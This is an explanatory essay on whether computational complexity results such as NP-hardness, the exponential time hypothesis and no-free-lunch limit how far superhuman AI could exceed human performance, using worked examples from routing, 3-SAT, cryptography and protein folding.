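# Does computational hardness keep superhuman AI close to human performance?

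## The question, and the argument that computational hardness limits superhuman ability

Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. Many of its best-known results concern problems that nobody has found a fast way to solve, and probably nobody can. These results apply to every ordinary computer and presumably to human brains too. Since at least 2014, a number of writers have argued from them that a machine cleverer than any person would run into the same obstacles as people do, and so would not get much further than a very capable person or team. Others reply that we can infer almost nothing from the theorems about the gap between two imperfect problem-solvers. The answer bears on how much AI systems could eventually change science and work, and on how dangerous they could be.

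### Search spaces and hard problems

Suppose a delivery driver must leave her depot, call at ten cities in whatever order she likes, and return, and she wants the shortest route. The set of all candidate solutions, plans or moves among which a problem-solver must choose is the *search space*. Here it consists of the possible orders. The driver has ten choices for the first city, nine for the second and so on down to one, which makes 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders. The same multiplication for 20 and 30 cities gives these figures:

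| Cities | Possible orders | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 million | 4 thousandths of a second |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 77 years |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10^32 | 8 million billion years |

A computer that plans a delivery route by trying every order of the cities, at a billion orders a second, can get through 16 cities in a day. Thirty cities would take it roughly 600,000 times the age of the universe. A computer a million times faster could manage only 21 cities in a day. People who make the hardness argument have roughly this picture in mind, where a vast advantage in speed adds only five cities. Nobody actually plans routes by trying every order, though, and much of the disagreement is about what cleverer methods can do.

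An *instance* is one case of a problem, such as one list of cities with the distances between them. A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the instance's size, such as its square or cube. If the steps grow as the square, doubling the size quadruples the work, whereas if they grow exponentially, every few extra cities double it. A problem is *intractable* if no method solves every instance of it in polynomial time.

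P and NP are two classes of yes-or-no questions. Scott Aaronson's *P ?= NP* (2017) defines P as the questions that a standard computer can answer in polynomial time, and NP as those for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a round trip through these cities shorter than 2,000 kilometres?" is in NP, because anyone shown a short enough route can check it by adding up the distances. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for answering the question without being shown a route. The P versus NP question is whether everything in NP is also in P. Most computer scientists think the answer is no (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

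A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for all of them. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called *NP-complete*. Finding the shortest round trip is NP-hard, and so is choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. The blog post *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* adds the problems of scheduling exams, planning wedding seating and arranging meetings for a dozen busy people. Computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems are intractable, but proving this would require proving that P ≠ NP.

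People who face such problems resort to *heuristics*, methods that often find good solutions but guarantee neither success nor the best answer. The driver might always go to the nearest city she has not yet visited. Somebody arranging a meeting might start with the person who is hardest to schedule and work down the list, backtracking when two schedules conflict.

### The argument as a chain of premises

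The fullest statement of the hardness argument comes from an opponent of it. The independent essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, gathered remarks by several sceptics and filled in the missing steps. Slightly simplified, the chain runs:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve, whether the agent is a human or a machine, are NP-hard or otherwise in a difficult class. Route planning, theorem proving and playing Go are among the examples.
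2. Anyone can solve such tasks only at small sizes.
3. So the best agent solves only slightly larger cases than the others do.
4. A slightly larger case brings a reward that is only slightly greater.
5. Slightly greater rewards make only a small difference in the long run.
6. So an AI system that became the best agent would have only small long-run effects.
7. If each AI system has small effects, all of them together have small effects.
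8. So the arrival of intelligent machines would change little in total.

Gwern accepts that the argument's conclusion follows from its premises, but describes each of the first five premises as questionable or false.

Complexity theory bears on only the first three premises, which concern tasks and the sizes at which agents can solve them. Premises 4 and 5 concern pay-offs, such as money or elections won, and no theorem connects these with the size of the instance an agent can solve. A defender of the argument needs separate evidence for those two premises, perhaps from markets or history. Premise 7 depends on how many AI systems there are, which could be many because software is easy to copy, and on how their effects combine.

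The word "slightly" is also somewhat ambiguous. The machine that handles 21 cities instead of 16 has gained five cities, but it can also handle a search space about 2.4 million times as large. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters depends on how useful an extra city is.

### Who has argued this, and how strongly

Hardly anyone defends the whole chain of argument in print. The writers who make similar arguments were arguing against different opponents, and some claim much more than others.

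In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam considers the "hard takeoff", a scenario in which an AI system redesigns itself into something godlike almost at once. He calls this almost certainly wrong, because interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. His example is chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times over since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet exact calculations remain hopeless for systems with more than a few electrons. Chemists approximate instead, and by his account the work in even the fastest and crudest approximations grows with the square of the system's size. If designing a mind is similar, each round of self-improvement yields less than the one before. Naam is therefore confident that there will be no sudden runaway, but he fully expects that digital minds with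 human-level or greater reasoning are possible. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, answered the original version of Naam's post by comparing the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, in that both depend on a string of probabilities, none of which anybody knows precisely enough.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh treats the theory more carefully. Computational complexity is one of six arguments he offers against runaway growth in machine intelligence. Even exponential improvement in computers cannot keep pace with an algorithm whose running time grows faster than exponentially. And no improvement will make an undecidable problem decidable (no program gives the right answer to such a problem in every case). Walsh concedes that a lot of complexity theory is about the worst case, while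 much of AI consists of heuristics for problems that are intractable only in the worst case. He answers that heuristics have limits too, and that some classes of problem will remain which "even a super-human intelligence cannot solve well, even approximately."

If P ≠ NP, this is true of some problems. Premise 1 of the chain needs it to be true of most problems that matter, and Walsh does not try to count them in the paper. He also does not use the point to deny that superhuman machines are coming; in 2016 he expected them in 30 or 40 years. He sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is close to whatever limit there is, or that the limit is far above us.

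The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy examined the six arguments a year later in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). On complexity, he replied that a machine does not have to solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He also suggested that quantum computers, or an undiscovered kind of "hypercomputation", could overcome most of the limits. That suggestion looks much weaker than the rest of his reply, because nobody has built a hypercomputer and, as Aaronson reports, computer scientists conjecture that some NP problems are hard even for a quantum computer.

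In the reply, Yampolskiy also quotes a passage he wrote in 2015, in which he claimed that certain classes of problem will only ever have approximate solutions (assuming that P and NP differ), and that any improvement in those solutions will come from more hardware, not more intelligence. This is a stronger claim than any in Walsh's paper. If it were right, nobody could improve a heuristic by thinking harder about it, and a cleverer machine with the same hardware as its rivals would gain nothing on these problems. Yampolskiy doesn't explicitly withdraw the claim in the 2017 paper, though the paper tends toward the opposite view.

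In *The Myth of The Innovation Menace*, Nathan Myhrvold (2018), a technologist and former Microsoft executive, tries to calm fears about jobs. He points out that NASA now employs far more programmers and mathematicians than it ever employed human "computers". He adds that theorists have shown some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, and concludes that there is no end in sight to the employment of people who push back the boundary. But those problems are difficult for people as well, so their hardness gives no reason to expect that humans will be the ones who push it back. Gwern, responding to a similar passage by Myhrvold, also objects that chess and Go are hard in the relevant technical sense, yet machines already beat everybody at both. Myhrvold himself thinks that machines smarter than us will exist one day, but in 2018 he did not expect them in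 the foreseeable future.

The boldest and most recent version of the argument comes from Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory FAIR. Adams directs it at people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) argues that nobody can prove theorems about what an intelligent system could do, because "intelligence" has no agreed technical meaning. Hardness does have one, and it covers every possible solver. Adams argues that intractable problems limit humans everywhere and would limit a superintelligence in the same way. Engineers could even create such limits on purpose, he suggests, much as cryptographers protect a message by forcing an attacker to solve a hard problem. He concludes that most people who expect AI to end human life or employment have made something like a divide-by-zero error.

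Even if computational hardness limits both humans and AI, as the post argues, the post gives no estimate of how high those limits are or how close people already are to them. A superintelligence could be subject to the same limits and still be very far ahead of people.

Aaronson had made this objection in general form in his 2017 survey. He thinks the P versus NP question matters greatly to AI but has no bearing on the differences between humans and machines, because the limit, if it exists, plausibly applies to brains as well as computers. Robots trying to defeat humanity would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution, not a fast method for every problem in NP. In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, he similarly calls mathematics "an extremely hit-or-miss business" that people carry on using evolved heuristics and the ideas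 mathematicians have accumulated over a few thousand years.

This shifts the dispute to whether many heuristics much better than ours exist, or whether evolution and culture have already found most of the ones worth having. The definition of NP doesn't help to decide between these possibilities. Aaronson warns that people who explicitly ask for the best possible solution often end up with the hard instances, which somewhat favours the sceptics. Some of the disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* opens with the claim that even superhuman intelligences will struggle with such problems, but in the discussion underneath, its writer mostly agrees with Gwern and claims only that complexity is a soft limit in some circumstances.

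### Three views that are easy to confuse

People who predict that machines will not far surpass humans may mean either of two things. On the *shared-limit view*, hardness or noise keeps machines at or slightly above the level of the best humans on most tasks that matter. Noise means that the outcome is partly random or that nobody has the information needed to predict it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make shared-limit predictions about forecasting and persuasion. On the *narrow-region view*, machines far exceed humans, but only on families of problems with special structure or fast feedback. Both views conflict with the *broad-advantage view*, on which machines can far exceed the best humans and teams on most tasks that matter.

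"Superhuman only in narrow regions" and "little better than a good team" are different forecasts. The first limits the number of tasks on which a machine leads, and the second limits the size of its lead. A machine that designs computer chips so well that no team of engineers could match it in a century, but is otherwise an average office worker, would fit only the first. A machine that performs slightly better than the best ten-person team in law, physics, logistics and everything else would fit only the second. A machine that plays chess slightly better than a team of grandmasters and does nothing else well would fit both. If the broad-advantage view is correct, both forecasts are wrong.

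The distinction matters in practice because a million copies of the all-round machine might change the world more than the chip designer would, even with only a small lead on each task. The two forecasts also tend to have different grounds. The shared-limit view is usually based on theorems or randomness, which effort can't remove, while a narrow-region view need not involve complexity at all. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), for example, describes an AI industry that once searched for general intelligence and has since converged on coding and AI research, and it questions the usual inference that superintelligence in every domain would follow soon after that research is automated. If the obstacle in other domains is a lack of practice and feedback, more data might remove it, but more data would not make the worst case of an NP-hard problem any easier.

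An overwhelming machine victory in one field is evidence against a shared limit in that field, but the narrow-region view also predicts such victories, so one victory does not establish the broad-advantage view. Refuting the hardness argument would not establish that view either. Gwern concludes that complexity classes offer little guidance about what humans or AI systems can do.

### Compared with whom?

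The size of a machine's lead also depends on the human side of the comparison, the *comparison baseline*. Four are in common use:

- One unaided expert works alone from memory and skill, as a chess champion does at the board.
- A team divides the work and checks its own mistakes, and it can be very large: Naam compares the first smarter-than-human AI with the tens or hundreds of thousands of people, and their computers, whose work went into making it.
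- People with ordinary software have spreadsheets, databases and optimisation programs, so that, as Myhrvold remarks of Excel, even a schoolchild can add up a long column of numbers.
- People with AI help have the use of an AI system as well, and the comparison then measures what the people add to it; in chess and Go, according to Gwern, they had stopped adding anything by 2018.

The same AI system can seem far better than people or close to them, depending on whether the people have tools. An experienced dispatcher with a pencil will probably do much worse than a computer at planning a 30-city route. If she has a route-planning program, most of the gap may disappear, because the AI system would have no reason to work out the route by itself either. A commenter on *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* observed, about packing a suitcase, that a language model only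 has to recognise the kind of problem and call a solver.

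## What hardness theorems rule out and what they leave open

Packing a suitcase is an NP-hard problem, so it may seem odd that there is any solver for a language model to call. But an NP-hardness proof rules out less than people often suppose. If P ≠ NP and a problem is NP-hard, then no method can do all of these at once:

- handle every instance of the problem;
- return an exactly correct answer;
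- do so without ever failing;
- keep its running time below a fixed power of the instance's size, however large the instances grow.

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes much the same statement and adds that it holds even for a superintelligence. That is right, but the theorem does not apply to a method that gives up any one of the four, and nearly every useful solver gives up at least one.

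Much of the evidence concerns 3-satisfiability, or *3-SAT*. In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) picture it as n on/off switches (*variables*) and a list of rules (*clauses*). Each rule names up to three switches and a position for each, and is obeyed if at least one of them is in its named position. The task is to find a setting of the switches that obeys every rule, or to establish that there is none. With 100 switches, there are about 10^30 settings. Engineers translate many practical questions into this form, such as whether a chip design can ever produce a wrong output.

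### What more computing power buys

Suppose a method takes c^n steps on an instance of size n. A budget of B steps gets it to size log B ÷ log c. A budget a million times larger therefore adds log 1,000,000 ÷ log c to the size, whatever the budget was before. If the method takes n^2 steps, the larger budget multiplies the size by 1,000. With rounded figures:

| Steps needed at size n | Size reached with 10^12 steps | Size reached with 10^18 steps | Effect of the millionfold budget |
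|---|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 40 | 60 | adds 20 |
| 2^(n/2) | 80 | 120 | adds 40 |
| 1.3^n | 105 | 158 | adds 53 |
| 2^√n | 1,600 | 3,600 | roughly doubles the size |
| n^2 | 1 million | 1 billion | multiplies the size by 1,000 |

The 1.3^n row is close to the real case of 3-SAT, where until October 2026 the fastest method with a proven worst-case bound took about 1.307^n steps.

A better method can help far more than a larger computing budget. Suppose a bookkeeper has n unpaid invoices and wants to know whether some of them add up exactly to a payment she has received. Trying every subset takes 2^n steps. In 1974 Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni published a faster method, which splits the invoices into two halves, lists every total that each half can make, sorts both lists, and looks for one total from each list that together equal the payment. Each half has only 2^(n/2) subsets. With 80 invoices,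 trying every subset at a billion a second would take 38 million years, while the two lists have about a trillion entries each and a computer with enough memory could process them in hours. The faster method doubles the number of invoices she can handle with any given computing budget. To match what it does in a trillion steps, the old method would need a trillion times more computing power.

Something similar happens with the delivery driver's 30 cities, for which trying every order would take 8 million billion years. A method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 records only the shortest route for each combination of cities she might have visited so far and city where she might now be. It needs roughly n² × 2^n steps, which take about 16 minutes for 30 cities. In a day, an ordinary computer can solve the problem for 35 cities with the Held–Karp method, far more than a computer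 a million times faster could manage in that time by trying every order.

So extra computing power helps little against exponential growth, while better methods can help a lot. This counts heavily against Yampolskiy's 2015 claim that progress on such problems will come only from hardware, not from intelligence. But there may not always be a better method left to find. The base in the 3-SAT bound fell from 1.618 in 1985 to 1.334 in 1999 and then to 1.307, but a refinement in July 2026 changed only the eighth decimal place. For routes with arbitrary distances, the best proven base has been 2 since 1962.

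### Whether the growth must be exponential

Even if P ≠ NP, 3-SAT could still take less than exponential time. Its running time could grow like n^(log n), which grows faster than every polynomial but much more slowly than 2^n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi therefore proposed a stronger assumption, the *exponential time hypothesis*, under which every 3-SAT method needs at least c^n steps for some fixed c greater than 1. Hundreds of later results depend on this hypothesis.

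On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had found an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as 2 to the power of roughly n log log n ÷ √(log n). This exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n as n grows, which the hypothesis forbids. Brunner and colleagues treat the matter as settled, but in early December Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) reported that an independent examination, which Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams were helping to run, was still under way.

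Even if both proofs are right, nobody will solve a real 3-SAT instance any faster because of them. Dias and Lima traced the constants hidden in OpenAI's proof. For inputs with a bounded number of rules per switch, they found that the proof guarantees no gain over trying every setting until the number of switches and rules together has more than a billion binary digits, which makes the instance too large for any computer to write down. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that the central method of Anthropic's algorithm cannot gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), Anthropic's paper states that the result has no bearing on solving formulas in practice. Impagliazzo told AFP that almost nobody outside his field would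 notice immediate consequences (*Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

The theoretical barrier also moved less than the headlines suggested. In 1990, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed a weaker hypothesis that rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99) but permits the new running time. Brunner and colleagues show that most of the lower bounds that depended on the exponential time hypothesis still hold under this weaker hypothesis, with very slightly smaller exponents. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) reports that the new algorithms should extend to problems such as choosing the fewest sets that cover a list of items, but apparently not to problems whose solution must form a single connected network. The natural translation of such a problem into 3-SAT uses about n log n variables, which is enough to eliminate the saving.

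Theorems about what happens as problems grow without limit are therefore weak evidence about the sizes people care about, whether they show problems to be hard or easy. Even a proof that P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice, the cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Axios (*AI’s assault on the impossible*, 2026). Such a proof looks less likely than ever. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that VP and VNP, the algebraic analogues of P and NP, differ. This does not settle whether P = NP, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Aaronson now feels, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off.

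### The instances that come up in practice

An NP-hardness proof needs only some hard instances at each size, and these may be nothing like the instances people want to solve. In a 2012 paper on automated planning, quoted by Gwern, Jussi Rintanen described solving planning problems by translating them into satisfiability problems and running a solver. One satellite-scheduling problem became a formula with 19.9 million variables and 70 million clauses. The number of ways to set those variables has about six million digits. Rintanen's planner found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never had to undo a guess. This was an extreme case, but he describes instances with up to two million variables as typical.

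A modern satisfiability solver rules out many settings at once instead of testing them one by one. It guesses the position of one switch, works out which other positions the rules now force, and repeats until either every rule holds or two forced positions conflict. After a conflict, it identifies the guesses that caused it and adds a rule forbidding that combination. A rule that forbids one combination of three switches eliminates an eighth of all possible settings.

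This works well when the instance has suitable structure. In the simplest example, from Dias and Lima, 100 switches form two groups of 50 and no rule links the groups, so there are only 2 × 2^50 settings to try instead of 2^100, about 560 trillion times fewer. Industrial instances rarely split so cleanly, but many consist of loosely connected parts because people design machines and timetables in parts. Researchers still can't fully explain why solvers do so well on industrial instances.

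Sometimes the theorems also reflect this structure. If the cities in a route-planning problem are points on a flat map, with straight-line distances, the problem is still NP-hard, but its difficulty grows much more slowly with the number of cities, n. Brunner and colleagues list a lower bound of roughly 2^√n for this case, compared with 2^n for many graph problems. In 2018, Mark de Berg and colleagues published a method whose running time matches the 2^√n bound up to a constant in the exponent.

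The success stories partly reflect selection. Engineers learn which formulations their solvers can handle, and a planning problem that no solver can handle tends not to become a standard benchmark. An opponent can also look for bad instances on purpose. Gwern mentions Quicksort, which is usually faster than other sorting methods but in the worst case takes time proportional to n² to sort n items. An attacker who controls the input can use this to bring a server to a halt.

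### Settling for nearly the best answer

On 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip of 855,597 units through 24,978 places in Sweden. By June, researchers had established that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was at most 69 units, or less than 0.01 per cent, longer than the best possible. They needed until May 2004, and the equivalent of 85 years on one computer, to prove that his route was the shortest. Eurasia Review uses this example to distinguish finding a good answer from proving that there is no better one.

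Researchers can bound the length of the best route without knowing the route by relaxing the rules. They allow a "route" to use fractions of roads, such as half of one and half of another, as long as the fractions at every city add up to two. A computer can quickly find the shortest fractional route, which can't be longer than the shortest real one because every real route also meets this condition. Adding more conditions that all real routes satisfy raises this lower bound.

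William Cook and colleagues used these techniques to solve an 85,900-city instance exactly in 2006. Its "cities" are points on a computer chip, and the number of possible orders has more than 386,000 digits. Gwern reports that a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world had an optimality gap of 0.0474% by 2007. In 2025, a team that included Cook and Helsgaun found a walking route through 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved it optimal.

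No intelligence can therefore beat the 2007 world tour by more than about 0.05%, so a superhuman route-planner would have almost no advantage on this problem over people with ordinary software. Its lead would be tiny because existing heuristics are so good. The shared-limit view also predicts a tiny lead, but usually on the grounds that the problem is too hard for everyone. The limit applies only to the problem as stated, and a firm might instead move its depots or stop serving some addresses. Gwern gives the example of a warehouse whose owners paint lines on the floor so that the robots can always locate themselves, which is much easier than building robots with better vision.

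Closing the last fraction of a per cent can take a great deal of computation, as the Sweden example shows, and *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* correctly says that the work can grow exponentially as the standard for "good enough" rises. How close a fast method is guaranteed to get to the best answer depends on the problem. For packing a bag, polynomial-time methods can guarantee a value within 1% of the best, or within any other fixed percentage. For routes with arbitrary distances, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a route within even a thousand times the length of the shortest.

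One hardness theorem concerns *MAX-3SAT*, a problem in which the rules may conflict and the task is to obey as many as possible. If each rule mentions exactly three different switches, only one of the eight ways to set those switches breaks it. Setting every switch by tossing a coin therefore obeys seven eighths of the rules on average. Johan Håstad proved in the late 1990s that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to beat seven eighths by any fixed margin, even on instances where some setting obeys every rule.

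Much more time would not remove every limit of this kind. Brunner and colleagues show that, if the 1990 hypothesis is true, even methods that take almost exponential time leave some fixed gap for MAX-3SAT.

Opponents of the hardness argument tend to say "just approximate" and usually give these results less attention than they deserve. But these results are also about the worst case. The instances in Håstad's proof are built through an elaborate encoding of other hard problems, while on Rintanen's planning problems a solver finds a solution that satisfies all 70 million rules.

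### Methods that may fail

Accepting a small chance of error can make a problem much easier or hardly easier at all. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) reports that three computer scientists in Kanpur proved in 2002 that primality testing is in P. Programmers had been testing large numbers for primality quickly since the late 1970s, using randomized methods. A number that isn't prime passes one round of the standard test at most a quarter of the time, so the chance that it passes 40 rounds is below one in 10^24. Gwern remarks that a cosmic ray is more likely to cause a hardware error than such methods are to give a wrong answer.

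Random choices help with 3-SAT too. In 1999 Uwe Schöning analysed a simple method that sets all the switches at random, then repeatedly picks any broken rule and flips one of its switches at random. If this hasn't worked after 3n flips, where n is the number of switches, the method starts afresh. The number of fresh starts it needs grows like 1.334^n. With 50 switches that is on the order of two million, compared with about 10^15 possible settings.

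This is still exponential, and most theorists believe that randomness alone never makes an NP-hard problem easy on every instance. The larger gain comes from accepting that some instances will not be solved at all. A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* objects that approximate and probabilistic methods introduce errors, which accumulate over a long plan. This is true in general (if each of a hundred steps works 99% of the time, all of them succeed only 37% of the time), but it matters less for problems in NP, where anyone can easily check a proposed solution before relying on it. A claim that no solution exists is harder to check. If Schöning's method runs all night without finding a valid setting, there may be none, or its random choices may have missed one.

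### Problems that are hard on average

A defender of the hardness argument can reply that some problems are hard in nearly every instance. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) lists how often truly hard problems are hard, if such problems exist, as one of the field's fundamental questions.

One candidate is random 3-SAT, where each rule applies to switches chosen at random. A valid setting almost always exists when there are few rules per switch, and almost never when there are many. The change is abrupt, at about 4.26 rules per switch, and instances near that threshold are much harder than others. Solvers that must also prove when no valid setting exists struggle there with several hundred switches, although the same kind of program can handle millions in an industrial instance. The random rules tie all the switches together, leaving no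 loosely connected parts to exploit. *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* gives a method for random instances that is faster than the known worst-case methods but still takes exponential time.

In other random problems, we can prove that good solutions exist, but nobody knows how to find them efficiently. Imagine a network of a million people in which a coin toss decides whether each pair are friends. A short calculation shows that it almost certainly contains a group of 33 people who are all friends with one another. The obvious way to find a large group is to pick somebody, then one of her friends, then somebody who is friends with both, and so on. Each choice roughly halves the remaining candidates, so they run out after about 20 choices, leaving a group of about 20 people. Cleverer searches gain a few more. As the network grows, the largest group approaches twice the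 size of the one the obvious method finds. In 1976 Richard Karp asked for an efficient method that reliably does even 1% better than the obvious one on very large networks, and nobody has found one.

The *overlap gap property* offers a partial explanation. It means that any two groups close to the largest possible size share either nearly all their members or hardly any. David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan used a pattern of this kind in 2014, for a closely related problem, to prove that a large class of methods must fail. A method is *stable* if a small change to the network changes its answer only slightly. If the network's friendships are replaced a few at a time until all of them are new, a stable method's answer must change in small steps from the original group to one that shares almost nobody with it. At some point the answer would have to share about half its members with the original group,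 but no group that large does. So a stable method can't consistently find groups close to the largest possible size.

Many familiar techniques are stable in this sense, including most kinds of step-by-step local improvement. A superhuman system limited to these techniques would do no better here than anyone else. But not every method is stable. When each rule requires an even (or odd) number of its three switches to be on, random instances also show the gap, but Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, solves them easily. Dias and Lima make a similar point about another family of formulas. The overlap gap property therefore rules out families of methods, however much computing power they use, but leaves open whether some unfamiliar method works.

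Cryptography depends on average-case hardness more than any other field does. A cipher is useful only if almost every randomly chosen key is hard to find, and P ≠ NP would not guarantee that. For some systems, average-case hardness follows from worst-case hardness. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai showed that anyone who could solve random instances of a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) could also solve the worst instances of a related one. If an attacker must try every key, the defender has a large advantage, because a millionfold increase in computing power can be cancelled by making the key 20 binary digits longer.

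Adams suggested that engineers could deliberately use hard problems to limit a superintelligence. This is the best support for the idea that computational hardness constrains superhuman AI, and probably the clearest case we have of a limit shared by humans and AI. But no one has proved that any practical cipher is secure. Axios reports that Aaronson is "virtually certain" that AI companies are holding back cryptographic "bombshells". He cites several reliable sources but doesn't name them, so outsiders can't assess the claim.

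There are also easier ways to read a message than breaking its cipher. Edward Snowden's leaks, which Gwern discusses, revealed that the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post to install bugs, planted weaknesses in software and obtained keys by subpoena. In the discussion under *10 quick takes about AGI*, a commenter who expects some ciphers to withstand even a superintelligence asks how this would help the owner of a secret if the machine could simply take the computer apart, though such a machine is speculative.

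### The no-free-lunch theorem

People sometimes appeal to a different result, David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 *no-free-lunch theorem* for search, which seems to show that no problem-solver can be generally better than another. The theorem covers methods that test candidates from a finite set one at a time, without repeats. All such methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to the candidates.

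A small case shows why. Three closed boxes each contain either a prize or nothing, which gives eight possible arrangements. A player finds a prize in the first box she opens in four of the eight, whichever box she picks. After opening a second box, she has found at least one prize in six of the eight, regardless of which box she chooses or how she uses what she saw in the first. The contents of one box give no information about the others because the average counts every arrangement equally. The same is true with a million boxes.

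The theorem is correct, but almost all the problems it averages over are random. For example, 20 switches have about a million settings, and each setting can be given a score of 0 or 1. Fewer than one in 2^1,000,000 of the possible ways to assign the scores could be produced by a computer program 10,000 binary digits long. Almost all the rest have no pattern that can be described in less space than a list of the scores. Real problems are rarely like that. If the delivery driver swaps two neighbouring stops, the length of her route changes only a little. In a typical problem from the theorem's average, the new length would be unrelated to the old one.

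If the average did represent the world, a chess champion would do no better than somebody who moved at random. Human expertise exists because the world presents a small and highly patterned selection of problems, and a machine can exploit the same patterns and possibly many that people have missed. The theorem does imply that any method that does better than chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others. This need not support the narrow-region view, because the losses can fall entirely on patternless problems that nobody will ever need to solve.

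## How learned shortcuts make some hard problems solvable

A computer can learn many of the patterns in a family of problems from solved cases, so nobody has to know them in advance. It can then use those patterns to decide which small part of a search space is worth examining. Machines have made progress this way on several problems that are NP-hard in general, including protein folding, which Naam used as an example of a hard problem.

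### How a learned heuristic cuts a search

Suppose a chemist wants to make a drug in ten steps, with 30 possible reactions at each step. There are 30^10 possible sequences, or about 590 trillion. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need about a week to check them all, and with 15 steps it would need about 455,000 years.

A search guided by a learned heuristic avoids most of this work. It usually runs in a loop:

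1. A model trained on past syntheses looks at the materials the chemist has so far and proposes a few promising reactions.
2. A scorer, which may be a second trained model or a simulation, estimates how likely each partial sequence is to lead to the drug.
3. The search extends the partial sequences with the best scores and drops the others.
4. The successes and failures become training examples for the next version of the model.

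If the model keeps only the three best reactions at each step, the number of complete ten-step sequences falls from 30^10 to 3^10, or 59,049, which is ten billion times fewer. The time falls by a smaller factor because trained models are slow. The search has to run the model 29,524 times, which takes about five minutes at a hundredth of a second per run. A 15-step search takes 20 hours instead of 455,000 years. If the scorer also keeps only the 100 best partial sequences at each step, the ten-step search examines fewer than 2,000 sequences, partial and complete.

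However, the model may discard the right reaction. Suppose that only one sequence works, and that at each step the right reaction has a 95% chance of being among the model's top three. Then the right sequence survives all ten cuts with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the chance at each step is 90%, the probability falls to 35%, and if it is 99%, the probability rises to 90%. A faster computer won't help if the right sequence is no longer among the 59,049 left to check. The chemist could keep five reactions per step, but then she would have 165 times as many sequences to check. She is much more likely to succeed if hundreds of different sequences would work, because one bad cut will rarely remove them all.

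Mistakes can also carry over from one model to the next. If the model never proposes a reaction that would have worked, the search never tries it, and the next model gets no evidence that it works. Designers therefore often make the search try some low-ranked options.

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram tried doing without the search. He trained a small language model to write out, in one go, whole solutions to a puzzle in which the player turns one string of letters into another by applying fixed rules. The model did well at first but made errors towards the end, and many of its steps broke the rules. Wolfram suggests letting the model choose only among moves the rules allow, which is close to the chemist's loop.

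This kind of search isn't guaranteed to succeed, so it doesn't conflict with the hardness theorems. It also wouldn't help with the patternless problems of the no-free-lunch theorem. But a smarter machine does benefit from it, because with the same computing power, a more accurate model is more likely to find the only sequence that works.

### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a compact shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the amino acid sequence cheaply, but working out the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a follow-up post that Gwern quotes, Naam listed "some important scenarios of protein folding" among exponentially difficult problems.

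The textbook way to predict a protein's shape is to look for the one with the lowest energy. Even if every link in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, there would be 3^100 shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that this search is NP-hard in a very simplified model, which treats the protein as a string of beads on a three-dimensional grid. Some beads are oily and the rest are not, and the energy falls with every pair of oily beads that sit side by side on the grid but are not neighbours on the string. Berger and Leighton showed how to write strings whose oily beads can form a perfect cube only if a certain collection of objects fits into a certain set of bins. Anyone who could find the lowest-energy shape of every string could therefore solve every case of the bin-packing problem, which is NP-hard.

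Berger and Leighton constructed those strings to be difficult, whereas evolution has favoured chains that don't get stuck, as Aaronson pointed out in 2005. A protein that took a billion years to find its shape would be useless to a cell, and most small proteins fold in a fraction of a second to a few minutes. A few do misfold, most famously the prions behind mad cow disease, but the proteins in living things are a very special subset of all possible chains.

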